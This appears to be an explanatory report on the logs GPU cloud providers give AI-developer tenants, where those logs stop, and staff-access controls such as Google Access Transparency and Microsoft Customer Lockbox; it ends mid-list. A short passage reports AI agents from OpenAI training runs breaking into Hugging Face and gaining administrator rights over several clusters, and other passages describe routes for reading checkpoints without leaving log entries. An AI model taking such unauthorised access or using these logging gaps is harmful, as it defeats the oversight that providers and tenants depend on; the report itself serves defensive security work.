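# What customers of rented GPU clouds can see of the provider's own activity

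## Who controls what on a rented GPU machine

Training a large AI model takes thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips working together for weeks, and most of the companies that do it rent at least part of that hardware. The customer, or tenant, uses the machines over a network, while the provider owns or operates them in a building that the tenant's engineers may never enter. Some providers are hyperscalers, the largest general cloud companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle. Others are neoclouds, newer firms such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda that mainly rent out GPUs. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are the tenants with the most to lose, because a trained model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

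Cloud companies divide security work with their tenants under what they call "shared responsibility". The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides machines among customers, while the tenant secures its own accounts, programs and data. The exact division depends on the kind of rental, and buyers can't assume that the provider understands it. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, advised businesses in November 2026 to find out "which layer has which responsibilities". He said that some well-known neoclouds he had talked to lacked a basic understanding of how to keep tenants apart.

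Shared responsibility defines who must protect each layer, but not who can see what happened there. A tenant can meet all of its own responsibilities and still have no record that would reveal a failure on the provider's side.

### One training job, from login to checkpoint

When a customer, or tenant, requests GPUs through a provider's website, the request goes to the control plane, the provider's systems for creating, changing and deleting rented resources. The control plane checks the tenant's permissions, picks the physical servers, or hosts, and starts them. The tenant can usually get an audit log showing who made each request, what they asked for, when, and from which address. But the provider's own engineers also work on the control plane, through internal routes. Someone with that access could copy a disk, add a user or restart a host from a different system image. Only the provider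 can record those commands unless they pass through the interface that the tenant uses.

Once the hosts are running, a scheduler decides which hosts run which parts of the job. The usual choices are Slurm, a queueing program from supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which starts and supervises containers (programs that are packaged with the files they need and share the host's operating system). The tenant can run the scheduler itself or leave that to the provider. The choice matters because an administrator of a Kubernetes cluster can start a program on any host in it and can usually read the passwords and keys that the cluster holds. Kubernetes can log every such command, but whoever runs its central components controls the log.

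The job runs on an operating system, nearly always Linux, which is the part of the machine the tenant can see best. With root (the administrator's account), the tenant's security team can record logins, new processes and network connections and send these records to its SIEM (security information and event management) system, where it collects and searches logs. The weights are in the machines' memory throughout the run, so an outsider with root can copy them.

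Sometimes the provider has root too. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis ran on clusters from 25 providers. On one cluster, the provider's infrastructure key gave root access to every host without a password. A login with that key would normally leave an entry in the host's log, but anyone with root can delete the entry unless the log has already been sent to another machine.

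If the tenant rented virtual machines, they run on a hypervisor, a program that divides a physical server into virtual machines and controls them. The hypervisor can pause a virtual machine, copy its memory and resume it, and the operating system inside has no dependable way to detect this. Only the provider can log these actions. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data in use encrypted or isolated from the host's owner, exists largely because of this problem.

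The next layer down is firmware, the software built into the mainboard, GPUs, disks and network cards. Some of it starts before the operating system and can feed the operating system false information. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove tampered firmware. A tenant with root can often read firmware version numbers, but the firmware itself supplies them, so tampered firmware could report false ones.

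Each server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer with its own network connection. A technician in another city can use it to cut the power, watch the screen, type at the keyboard or start the server from another disk. The BMC keeps an event log, which the provider holds. Nanos and colleagues consider any tenant access to the BMC network bad design because it can open a way to other customers' servers. They are surely right, but this means a tenant of a well-run cloud learns of BMC activity only if the provider shares the log.

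Traffic leaves many hosts through a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory, Linux system and management port. Providers use it to enforce firewall rules and separate tenants' networks, so an intruder on the DPU could watch or redirect what the host sends. The provider normally runs the DPU and holds its logs, though in one default mode root on the host can also reach the DPU. Nanos and colleagues point out that wiping a host's disk does not change the DPU's software.

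A second network, the backend, connects the GPUs so they can exchange gradients, which training uses to correct the weights at each step. On InfiniBand, a common type of backend network, partition keys determine which machines can communicate. The provider sets the keys and runs the switches. Anyone who controls them could map the machines running a job, disrupt the job or copy its traffic, much of which is unencrypted. The tenant sees only the bytes sent, errors and slowdowns at its own end of each connection.

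The job periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and training state, so that a crash doesn't erase weeks of work. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, the weights take 2 terabytes. Training usually also needs a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages for each parameter, at four bytes apiece. These add 12 terabytes, for a total of 14. The checkpoint is probably the best target in the system, since it holds the model in one place and remains there after the job ends.

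The provider runs the storage backend that holds a tenant's checkpoints. The tenant can often log reads made through the storage service's interface, but someone working directly on the backend's servers can bypass that interface and its logs. Encryption helps only if whoever takes the data can't use the key. The tenant can encrypt each checkpoint before writing it, but its hosts must then hold the key in memory, and the provider controls those hosts' baseboard management controller (BMC) and perhaps their hypervisor.

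The provider's staff work behind all of these layers. They include engineers with administrative accounts, support agents, and technicians who replace failed parts. Hardware in a cluster of this size fails often, so staff have good reasons to access the machines, and malicious access can look much like routine maintenance. The provider can record staff logins and movements through the building. The tenant can see this activity only in a staff access log, if the provider offers one.

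### Three ways to rent

Three common types of rental split control between tenant and provider at different layers. The split matters because whoever controls a layer can record what happens in it and can turn the recording off.

| Layer | Virtual machine | Managed Kubernetes on dedicated servers | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Tenant, if it installs its own | Provider runs the central components; tenant submits jobs and sees the logs the provider exports | Tenant |
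| Operating system | Tenant inside the virtual machine; provider on the host beneath | Shared: provider supplies and updates it, tenant often has root | Tenant |
| Hypervisor | Provider | Usually none | None |
| Host firmware and BMC | Provider | Provider | Provider; tenant can read some firmware versions |
| DPU and network | Provider | Provider | Provider, in most rentals |
| Storage backend | Provider | Provider | Provider, unless the tenant runs its own |
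| Control plane and staff | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Where the tenant's own recording stops | At the edge of the virtual machine | At the operating system, without the cluster's central components | At the operating system |

In a bare-metal rental the tenant gets the whole physical server, with no provider hypervisor beneath its operating system and no other tenants on the machine. Nanos and colleagues report that frontier developers tend to choose bare-metal clusters and generally give the neocloud's operators read-only access. Under this arrangement the tenant also holds the scheduler's logs. It changes very little about who controls the items in the lower rows of the table, which are nearly the same in all three columns.

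### What counts as a provider-side compromise

A provider-side compromise is any unauthorised reading or changing of a tenant's data, model or machines that begins in a layer the provider controls. For example, a thief might break into the provider's storage servers and copy a model checkpoint. Downloading the same checkpoint with a password tricked out of the tenant's engineer doesn't count, because that theft goes through the tenant's own account, where the tenant can detect it in its audit log. A provider-side compromise can start with an outside intruder, a provider employee or another tenant.

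An outside intruder who breaks into the provider's systems can use them as the provider would. Something close to this happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for others. The intruders were AI agents from OpenAI's training runs. Nanos and colleagues report that the agents began on 9 July by exploiting a service that processes uploaded datasets, and that by 11 July they had administrator rights on several of Hugging Face's Kubernetes clusters. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on 13 July. In a training cloud, the same rights would let an intruder start programs next to a customer's job.

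A dishonest or coerced employee does not need to break in, because they already have a working account and a plausible reason to use it. Any traces the provider keeps look like maintenance. If a manager ordered an employee to look at a tenant's work, the employee would use the same access, and it would be just as hard to notice.

Another tenant can also be the source if it breaks the isolation meant to confine it to its own machines. Nanos and colleagues showed that this can take very little skill. One neocloud had put several customers on shared Kubernetes components and was running software more than two years out of date. In an afternoon, the testers built an attack from one customer environment that ran commands inside another; they owned both environments. The provider eventually fixed the fault. Dedicated servers reduce this risk but do not remove it, because tenants still share networks,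 storage and a control plane. Tenants also use the same hosts one after another, so a customer who tampered with a DPU could leave the changes in place for the next customer.

### Who rents from whom in 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detail because it had to list its commitments when it filed to sell shares. Its amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Even if it leaves the capacity idle, Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion to three cloud companies that also compete with it (Google $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion, Microsoft $44.9 billion), according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

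OpenAI depends on renting too. About 81 percent of its cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article from Cape Fear Advisors. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the figure from OpenAI's audited accounts, and the Financial Times verified it.

Smaller providers also hold large contracts. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to the network company Akamai, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026). Its annual commitment to the neocloud Nscale is about 23 times Nscale's revenue, so Nscale, a young company, must build its security operation while it grows many times over. In April, CoreWeave announced a multi-year agreement with Anthropic, which press reports put at about $6.8 billion. CoreWeave's total backlog of signed contracts was about $132.5 billion in its third-quarter results, according to EconoTimes'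 *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

Hyperscalers such as Microsoft also rent capacity, in Microsoft's case from the neoclouds Nebius and IREN. Nanos and colleagues also found resellers on one platform, with customers of their own. A company that rents through an intermediary like these depends on two providers and may have a contract with only one.

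Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic is now setting up data centres under its own programme, Anthropic Direct, but that outside partners will secure and manage the sites. It is therefore also unclear who else can access the machines there.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has agreed to rent computers to Anthropic and Google, and it also develops the Grok models, which compete with theirs. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computers through 2029. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, which it expects in December, according to the filings quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, about $30 billion in all, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks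 $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) reports that the deal runs from October 2026 to June 2029 and covers roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips.

Both tenants make models that compete with Grok, so the people who would normally run the lower layers work for a rival. This is not evidence that SpaceX has looked at a tenant's work. SpaceX stated in its prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at its COLOSSUS II data centre, one of the two sites where it rents capacity to Anthropic; Willison (2026) reproduced the passage in May. Either side can give 90 days' notice to end its agreement once initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that it could then rent the capacity to other customers or use it for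 its own models.

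## The logs tenants receive, and where they stop

A developer that rents GPUs from a competitor, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, would like to know what the provider's people and systems do to the machines it rents. As standard, cloud companies give tenants only an audit log, which records what people and programs do through the tenant's own accounts and interfaces, and some readings of hardware health. A log of access by the provider's staff, where one exists, is a separate feature.

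### Three kinds of record

Control-plane events are changes to rented resources: someone started a machine, created a storage bucket or gave a colleague new permissions. Crusoe's *Audit Logs*, a documentation page from a GPU neocloud, includes a sample entry. Shortened, it reads:

```
start_time: 2024-07-21T23:10:11Z   action: Start   target_type: VM
target_name: my-vm   actor_type: User   surface: Console   result: OK
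```

The full entry also includes the user's email and network address. If the user was asleep when the entry was recorded, the security team has reason to investigate.

Data-access events are reads and writes of the tenant's stored data. Providers also call them data events or data-plane events. They probably matter most to a frontier developer, because a checkpoint is stored data. An invented entry for a checkpoint download might look like this:

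```
time: 2026-12-01T02:14:07Z   action: GetObject   subject: training-job-7
bucket: checkpoints   key: step-41000/part-0212   status: OK
```

GetObject is the usual command for downloading one file, or "object", from cloud storage. A large checkpoint normally consists of many objects, so downloading it once can produce thousands of log entries.

Hardware health metrics are measurements of the machines, such as temperature, power draw, memory errors and lost network packets. Another invented example:

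```
time: 2026-12-01T02:20:00Z   node: gpu-0412   gpu: 5
uncorrectable_memory_errors: 3   temperature_c: 71   state: draining
```

A "node" is one server in the cluster, and "draining" means the scheduler has stopped giving it new work so that someone can repair it. Providers collect these numbers to keep long training runs going, and usually present them on dashboards. Nanos and colleagues found that some of these dashboards exposed other tenants' metadata by mistake. Unlike the first two entries, the health entry has no field for the person or program responsible.

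### AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle

All four hyperscalers record control-plane events automatically and provide the basic log for free. AWS's service is called CloudTrail. According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, every account has a searchable history of the last 90 days of "management events", AWS's term for control-plane events. To keep them longer, a tenant can create a "trail", which copies the events to a storage bucket, on average about five minutes after each action. The events can stay there for as long as the tenant pays for the storage.

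AWS leaves data events out of trails by default and never shows them in the free history, so a tenant has to add them to a trail to see them. AWS then charges $0.10 per 100,000 events. A job that reads a 14-terabyte checkpoint in 64-megabyte pieces makes about 220,000 requests, which would cost about 22 cents to log. Training data can be more expensive because a job may read it in a huge number of small pieces, but even a billion logged reads would cost only $1,000, before storage. A frontier developer therefore has no good financial reason to leave data events off for the buckets that hold its models.

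Google Cloud's audit logs contain four types of entry, according to its *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Admin Activity entries record changes that users make, and System Event entries record changes that Google's own systems make. Tenants can't disable either type. Google keeps both for a fixed 400 days, according to the security firm Cado Security. Data Access entries can take up a lot of space, so they are off by default except in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Turning them on may add to the tenant's bill. Policy Denied entries record requests that Google refused on security grounds. They are on by default, and the tenant pays to store them.

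System Event entries are the closest thing to a provider-side log in any hyperscaler's standard package, because they record Google's own actions. But they cover a narrow range of events. Google's example is an automatic scaling system adding a virtual machine to a group or removing one. An engineer who logs in to the host and copies a virtual machine's memory has not changed the configuration of any tenant resource, so there is no reason to expect an entry. Google also hides the caller's address when one of its services calls another over the internal production network, and the tenant sees the word "private" instead.

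Azure's activity log covers control-plane events and rarely includes reads. It is on by default and free for 90 days, according to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, and entries usually appear within 3 to 20 minutes. A tenant can keep the log for up to 12 years by exporting it to another Microsoft service. Separate resource logs cover data access, such as someone fetching a password from Azure's key vault, but Azure collects none until the tenant configures them.

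Oracle includes its Audit service at no cost and keeps entries for 365 days. For storage, Audit records events about buckets but not about the objects inside them, according to Oracle's *Overview of Audit*. A tenant would therefore see that someone deleted a bucket, but not that someone downloaded a checkpoint from it. To see the download, the tenant would need another source, such as Oracle's separate Logging service.

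AWS and Microsoft keep logs for 90 days at no charge, which is short for a serious intrusion. A tenant that discovers a theft after four months will have lost the earliest entries unless it exported them.

These companies have made their logs hard for customers to tamper with. AWS describes its CloudTrail event history as immutable and lets tenants check that log files haven't changed since delivery. Microsoft's customers can't edit or delete activity log entries. These protections help against an intruder who has taken over one of the tenant's accounts and wants to hide what they did. They don't help if the provider's own systems fail to write an entry, because AWS's check only compares a file with what CloudTrail originally delivered. Akamai, the network company with a large Anthropic contract, promises that relevant changes will generate log entries, and says the purpose is to stop users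 from hiding malicious actions.

### CoreWeave in detail

CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to Anthropic, has a better reputation than most neoclouds. It was the only provider to get the top rating in the first two editions of ClusterMAX, SemiAnalysis's ranking of GPU clouds. In December 2025 CoreWeave announced that customers would get "immediate, verifiable visibility into every access event within a CoreWeave environment", but its 2026 documentation describes less complete visibility.

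The main tool is Telemetry Relay, which copies logs from CoreWeave to a system that the tenant chooses. The tenant selects a "stream" (a category of logs), gives an "endpoint" (the destination) and connects the two with a "pipeline". In June 2026 CoreWeave began letting customers set this up without Support, once Support had enabled the feature for their organisation. By late July, according to CoreWeave, tenants could configure four streams and send them either to a web address, such as the intake of a SIEM, or to storage at AWS:

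- Console audit logs, for actions on CoreWeave's website.
- CoreWeave API audit logs, for requests that programs send to CoreWeave's control plane.
- Kubernetes API audit logs, for commands to the central components of a Kubernetes cluster.
- Kubernetes events, which are the cluster's notices about itself, for example that a container failed to start.

The Kubernetes API audit log is probably the best of these logs for spotting the provider's activity. If an intruder with a CoreWeave engineer's access started a program through the central components, the command should leave an entry, and Telemetry Relay could send a copy somewhere the intruder can't reach. But CoreWeave doesn't state whether the forwarded copy includes commands from its own staff and software, and anyone with root on a host can start a program there without going through Kubernetes.

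Customers who also want "platform logs" and "platform metrics" forwarded to them have to arrange it through CoreWeave Support, which offers to help them assess whether and when this is feasible. The Telemetry Relay documentation doesn't define platform logs. They could include logins to hosts and baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which would be very valuable, or only routine messages from CoreWeave's managed software. A customer with a contract worth billions can presumably find out and negotiate, but a start-up renting a few hundred GPUs may find that harder.

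None of the four self-service streams covers downloads from CoreWeave's object storage. For those CoreWeave has a separate audit log, and in October 2026, ten months after the announcement about "every access event", it was still in limited availability. CoreWeave describes how a tenant gets it:

1. The tenant asks Support for the feature, and CoreWeave creates a special bucket for the logs.
2. The tenant gives a CoreWeave service account permission to write to that bucket.
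3. The tenant tells CoreWeave that it has done so, and a CoreWeave administrator finishes the setup.
4. The tenant chooses what to log. It can turn on control-plane logging for the whole organisation, and data-plane logging (uploads, downloads, deletions and listings) for the organisation or for single buckets.

The last step is easy to get wrong, because turning on data-plane logging for an organisation covers only buckets created afterwards. The tenant has to enable logging for each existing bucket separately. Otherwise, a developer that already keeps its checkpoints on CoreWeave could turn on the organisation-wide setting, see log entries from new buckets and assume that everything was covered, while downloads from the old checkpoint bucket went unlogged. CoreWeave sensibly offers the choice because busy buckets produce a lot of log data, which the tenant pays to store.

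A tenant relying on the log might also learn of a theft only after the thief has copied the weights. CoreWeave collects entries into bundles at least every 15 minutes. At 100 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model in under three minutes, and a full 14-terabyte checkpoint in about 19. Entries can arrive out of order, both within and between bundles, so an alarm that depends on the sequence of events has to sort them first.

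CoreWeave's control-plane log for storage records when someone creates an access key or turns off audit logging, so a thief who disabled logging through the normal interface would leave evidence of it. But the log bucket is in CoreWeave's own storage. A tenant worried about activity on CoreWeave's side should therefore copy the entries elsewhere as they arrive.

### Nebius, Lambda, Crusoe and Together

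Nebius has a similar product with different gaps. It always logs actions on buckets, such as creating one or changing its settings. Nebius says that logs of actions on objects are in preview and off by default, and that a tenant must contact Support and then enable them for each bucket. The tenant can log all actions on objects or only those that change them. The second option would be a mistake for a checkpoint bucket, because it would not log downloads. Nebius also never logs some requests, including malformed ones and those it rejects because the caller has sent too many.

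More unusually, Nebius limits how many events it logs. Its *Quotas in Audit Logs* sets a default of 1,000 data-plane events per second in each region, and Nebius drops events above that. Suppose a job on 10,000 GPUs restarts after a crash, and the process on each GPU requests its own part of the checkpoint within the same two seconds. Nebius would log about 2,000 of those requests and leave out the other 8,000. If a thief were downloading files at the same time, the entries for those downloads could be missing too. Tenants can monitor how close they are to the quota, and large customers should do so.

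Getting logs out of Nebius also takes some effort. Its built-in export runs once and delivers the events from a fixed period to a bucket. For a continuous feed, Datadog's *Nebius Cloud* integration can collect tenant audit events, Kubernetes audit logs and serial console output, the text a machine prints as it starts up. This output might show that a virtual machine restarted unexpectedly, but not who restarted it.

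Lambda is easier to assess because it publishes its full list of events. Lambda's *Access and security* lists 27, including launching and terminating machines, creating SSH keys (used for logging in remotely) and changing a user's role. Lambda records them automatically and keeps them for six months. The list has no events for reading files, or for the hypervisor or firmware. It also has none for creating or deleting a shared filesystem, although customers can do both.

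Crusoe keeps its log for 90 days at no charge. Crusoe says the log covers actions taken through the control plane, but not data access or anything that happens inside a machine, such as an SSH login. The tenant's own host logs can record SSH logins, but not storage reads by other people.

Together AI lists GPU cluster and account guides on health checks, node repair, user roles and single sign-on, but none on audit logs. The company might still keep such logs or provide them on request. Its health monitoring looks more developed. Together AI's *GPU Clusters* advertises built-in health checks and repairs, with dashboards in private preview.

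### Below the interface

The tenant's log does not record reads made directly on the storage backend, because the provider writes the log at a front-end server. That server checks each request's credentials, collects the pieces of the file from the disks and logs the request. An administrator who reads those pieces on the disk servers bypasses it. Large storage systems spread a file across many disks, so the administrator might need access to several servers, but storage administrators often have that access.

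CoreWeave defines its data-plane log as covering "authenticated access to data". Judging from that definition and from how storage systems generally work, the log may cover only what a front-end server can observe and miss reads made directly from the disks below. CoreWeave may log its administrators' reads somewhere, but its storage log documentation doesn't list those records among the logs available to tenants.

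Google's front-end server doesn't write audit log entries for resources that anyone can open without logging in. An intruder could therefore make a checkpoint bucket public and download from it without producing Data Access entries. Changing the permission through the normal interface would create an Admin Activity entry, which an alert tenant could catch. If the intruder could change it through an internal Google route, the tenant might see neither the change nor the downloads. Google doesn't describe such a route, so this case is speculative.

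Other providers' definitions also suggest that tenants' logs leave out the provider's internal activity. AWS records actions by a user or by an AWS service on the user's behalf, which excludes an employee working on a host. Oracle's Audit records calls to public interfaces, so it leaves out calls to internal ones. Most companies don't draw attention to this, but *Audit History*, from the smaller infrastructure provider TeraSwitch, includes it in a list of limitations: "Some internal operations may not appear."

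Hardware metrics record faults but not what the provider's staff did. Suppose node gpu-0412 from the earlier example goes offline at 02:20 and a replacement joins the cluster 40 minutes later. The tenant can see the memory errors, the gap and the new node, but it can't tell which technician removed the old server, whether anyone copied its disks, or whether someone used the BMC before the errors began.

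The table is current as of early December 2026, except for Oracle's storage entry, which comes from a 2025 version of its documentation. "Silent" means the provider's audit log documentation mentions no such record. The gap in those cells is an inference, and the provider may keep the record privately or share it under a contract.

| Provider | Tenant's own actions | Storage requests | Hypervisor | Host firmware | Storage backend |
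|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | On; free for 90 days | Off; $0.10 per 100,000 events | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Google Cloud | On; free for 400 days | Off; may cost extra | Silent, apart from automatic configuration changes | Silent | Silent |
| Microsoft Azure | On; free for 90 days; few reads | Off until the tenant configures them | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Oracle Audit | On; free for 365 days | Bucket events only | Outside stated scope | Outside stated scope | Outside stated scope |
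| CoreWeave | Tenant can forward them | Limited availability; on request | Unclear: undefined "platform logs" through Support | Unclear, as for the hypervisor | Unclear, as for the hypervisor |
| Nebius | On | Object events off; in preview; volume limit | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Lambda | On; six months | Not in event list | Not in event list | Not in event list | Not in event list |
| Crusoe | On; free for 90 days | Reads excluded | Silent | Silent | Silent |
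| Together AI | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

### What ClusterMAX asks for

One reason for the empty right-hand side may be that buyers' standards don't ask for it. ClusterMAX is influential among companies choosing a GPU cloud, and vCluster's *The Platform Layer That Upgrades Your ClusterMAX™ Score*, a guide from a company that sells software to these clouds, lists five criteria for audit logs:

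- The log covers resource actions (create, start, stop and delete), administrative actions and billing.
- Each entry gives the actor's identity, the action, the target, the time and whether it succeeded.
- Customers can search the log through an API by resource type, project, user and date.
- The provider keeps entries for at least 90 days and lets customers export them.
- Only administrators can read the log, and it costs nothing extra.

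These five criteria are reasonable, and not every provider meets them. Lambda, for example, lets ordinary account members, not just administrators, retrieve audit logs. But all five concern the tenant's own actions. Crusoe's log matches the first criterion almost exactly but omits every read of stored data, so a provider could do very well on these criteria without recording who downloaded a model.

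The monitoring criteria are much more detailed. One group has 18 items, including GPU temperature, memory errors and fan speeds that the BMC reports. A tenant could therefore receive constant readings from the BMC and still have no record of who logged in to it. vCluster also lists ten criteria for storage performance and protection. Providers must say how well they protect checkpoints against loss, but none of the ten requires a record of who has read the checkpoints.

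## Showing customers when staff reach their machines

The standard logs that customers receive mostly leave out the provider's employees. One solution is to give customers a separate record of staff access and the power to refuse it. Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave all offer some version of this. Supporters of this approach accept that staff will sometimes need to reach a customer's machines, but they want the employee to give a reason, the customer to approve the access, and the provider to record it in a log that the customer can read.

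### Why let staff in at all

Large clusters break often, and some faults appear only while the customer's job is running. If one host keeps dropping off the network, an engineer may have to log in to diagnose it while the customer's model is in the host's memory. The customer could refuse access, but would then wait longer for the repair. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, a fault that stops a job on 10,000 GPUs wastes $25,000 an hour.

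When staff access a customer's machines, the customer is well placed to check on them because it knows whether it asked for help. Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency* suggests comparing staff access with the products and data in the customer's support cases. Suppose an engineer opens a checkpoint and cites a support case. The provider's security team would find a real case and an authorised employee, but the customer would know that the case was about an invoice and gave no reason to open the checkpoint.

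Requiring the customer's approval makes theft harder still. Someone who steals an engineer's laptop and password has to send the customer a request and wait for an answer before reaching the customer's data. A tired approver might say yes, but the request stays in the log. Employees also know the customer will find out, which probably deters casual snooping.

### Google's log of staff access

Google has two products for this. Access Transparency writes a log entry when Google's staff access a customer's content, and Access Approval asks the customer first. The log is on by default for every organisation, according to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, which includes a sample entry. Shortened, it reads:

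```
timestamp: 2017-12-18T16:06:24Z   product: Cloud Storage
method: GoogleInternal.Read   resource: BUCKET_NAME/objects/foo123
reason: CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT   detail: Case number: bar123
job_title: Engineering   employer: Google LLC   office: US   location: CA
```

In this example, a Google engineer whose office is in the United States accessed a stored file while working from Canada, because of a support case. A frontier developer would want to see this entry if the file were part of a checkpoint.

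The entry has no field for the employee's name, so a tenant can't tell whether several entries came from the same person. An event ID links accesses that share a justification. If the job title is "Support Agent", an AI agent made the access, and the entry gives no location.

Google Cloud uses five reason codes for staff access: answering the customer's support request, troubleshooting on Google's own initiative, responding to a production alert, reviewing an account for security or abuse, and complying with a legal request. A tenant can check the support code against its own tickets. It can't check the troubleshooting code this way because Google doesn't share its internal ticket numbers, so a dishonest engineer could use that code with less risk of the tenant noticing.

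The log also doesn't show exactly what the employee read or copied. An entry marked DATA_READ means the employee had permission to read customer data, but Google warns that it doesn't confirm they read any. None of the documented fields gives the amount of data, so glancing at a file and copying it could leave similar entries.

Coverage is very good for AI training. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists Compute Engine (the virtual machines through which Google rents out GPUs), Google Kubernetes Engine and Cloud TPU (Google's own AI chips). It also lists the main places to store a checkpoint: Cloud Storage, Persistent Disk, Filestore and Managed Lustre. The main exception is the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, called Vertex AI in an earlier version of the list. Google warns that it doesn't always log staff access to data there. A developer that trains directly on Compute Engine or TPUs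 avoids this problem.

Google's staff can also make changes through its internal interface. Google's examples include suspending a virtual machine and setting a resource's permissions. An insider might therefore be able to make a bucket of checkpoints public without using the customer's interface. Access Transparency should record that change, but not any later downloads.

It is less clear whether a log entry would appear if an engineer logged in to a host and copied a virtual machine's memory. Google Cloud's *Overview of administrative access controls* defines human access as anything that "can grant a human access to user content" and puts all of it in scope. By that definition, the copy should produce an entry. But Google's examples of logged methods are all calls to programming interfaces, not logins to a host.

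### Five things Google leaves out

Google's overview also has the heading "Access logging is universal", which is too strong. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists five cases in which staff or systems touch a customer's resources and the log gets no entry:

- The law forbids Google to tell the customer.
- The customer gave the employee access through its own permission settings. The employee's actions then go to the ordinary audit logs, if the customer has turned them on.
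- The access doesn't target customer data. Google's example is a query for the average size of records in a database that holds many customers' content.
- The access involves only public identifiers or the names of resources, such as projects, buckets, virtual machines and clusters.
- The access comes from Google's standard automated systems and code.

Because of the legal exclusion, the log might not show access made under a secret government order. Google has a reason code for legal requests, but can use it only when it is allowed to tell the customer. The exclusion for names is minor, although a developer with an unannounced model might want to choose bucket names that don't reveal it.

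The exclusion for automated systems is probably the biggest. Google Cloud's example is programs that regularly hash customers' content (compute a short fingerprint of it) to check for corruption. Leaving these reads out of the log is sensible, because recording every one would make the few entries that involve people hard to find. If an employee uses an automated path to reach content, Google counts that as human access and logs it.

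An attacker could still try to change the automated code. Google requires several people to review such code for security and privacy, and checks that each automated job comes from code that passed this review. A malicious change would be hard to get through, but an attacker who succeeded could read checkpoints without creating any Access Transparency entries.

### Asking for the customer's approval

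With Access Approval, which is optional, the customer gets an email or an automated message when a Google employee needs access, and can answer in the console or through an API. Google signs each request cryptographically so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and the customer can supply the signing key. Customers can revoke an approval at any time, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*. Otherwise access ends when the approval expires or the reason for access no longer applies, for example because the support case has closed. If the customer ignores a request, Google continues to deny access, according to Google Cloud's *Approve requests*.

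Google Cloud's separate *Supported services* list for Access Approval also covers Compute Engine, Cloud TPU and the main storage products. A cautious developer can allow only requests that cite its own support cases, which would block an engineer whose stated reason is vague troubleshooting.

But the customer doesn't always get to decide, because the five exclusions also apply to Access Approval and Google Cloud can approve its own request in urgent outages. The customer's records then show the request as "auto approved". Google turns off automatic approval for customers on two products aimed at strict data control, EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners. Other customers can require a signature from a key they manage and add Key Access Justifications, which gives them a reason each time Google needs their key to decrypt stored data. That protects a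 checkpoint on disk better than it protects weights in memory, which the job has already decrypted.

Google Cloud lets customers veto staff access to their data, but its engineers can reach the data without approval during an outage if Google decides that there isn't time to ask. Google Cloud (2020) described this exception in the same white paper on staff access in which it called customers "the ultimate arbiter of access to their data". The exception may well be good engineering, but developers should know about it.

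### Microsoft's Customer Lockbox

Microsoft's equivalent for Azure, Customer Lockbox, is mainly an approval system. Microsoft says a typical request begins with a support ticket. If the support engineer can't solve the problem with standard tools, they request temporary extra permissions through an internal system. Approval depends on what the engineer wants to reach, how they signed in and what level of permissions they need, and a Microsoft manager may also have to approve the request. The customer gets a Lockbox request only if the work needs direct access to its data.

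The customer's approvers receive an email and have four days to answer. If nobody answers, the request expires and the engineer gets no access. If someone approves, access lasts for the period stated in the request. Microsoft can also request access after finding a problem itself.

Many security teams let administrators hold powerful roles only for short periods, and make them activate the role each time. Microsoft recognises only approvers whose role was active before it began processing the request, so a company that follows this good practice could receive a request that nobody there can approve.

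Lockbox covers Azure's virtual machines, Azure Kubernetes Service, Azure Storage and the Azure OpenAI service. A 2025 list of covered services didn't include Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's managed service for training models. Lockbox is free, but Miller (2026) points out in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* that it requires an Azure support plan, which could shut out companies that buy support from someone else.

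The events Microsoft lists for Lockbox are the creation, approval, denial and expiry of requests. None of them shows what the engineer did after getting in, so Miller, an analyst who covers Microsoft, seems generous in writing that Lockbox helps ensure a complete audit trail of access. Miller also advises customers to start with well-managed encryption keys, so that their data stays protected even if Microsoft's staff reach the infrastructure.

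Microsoft also lists cases that trigger no request:

- Emergencies outside standard procedures, such as a major outage, a risk of data loss or a security investigation. Microsoft says that these are rare and that most don't require access to customer data.
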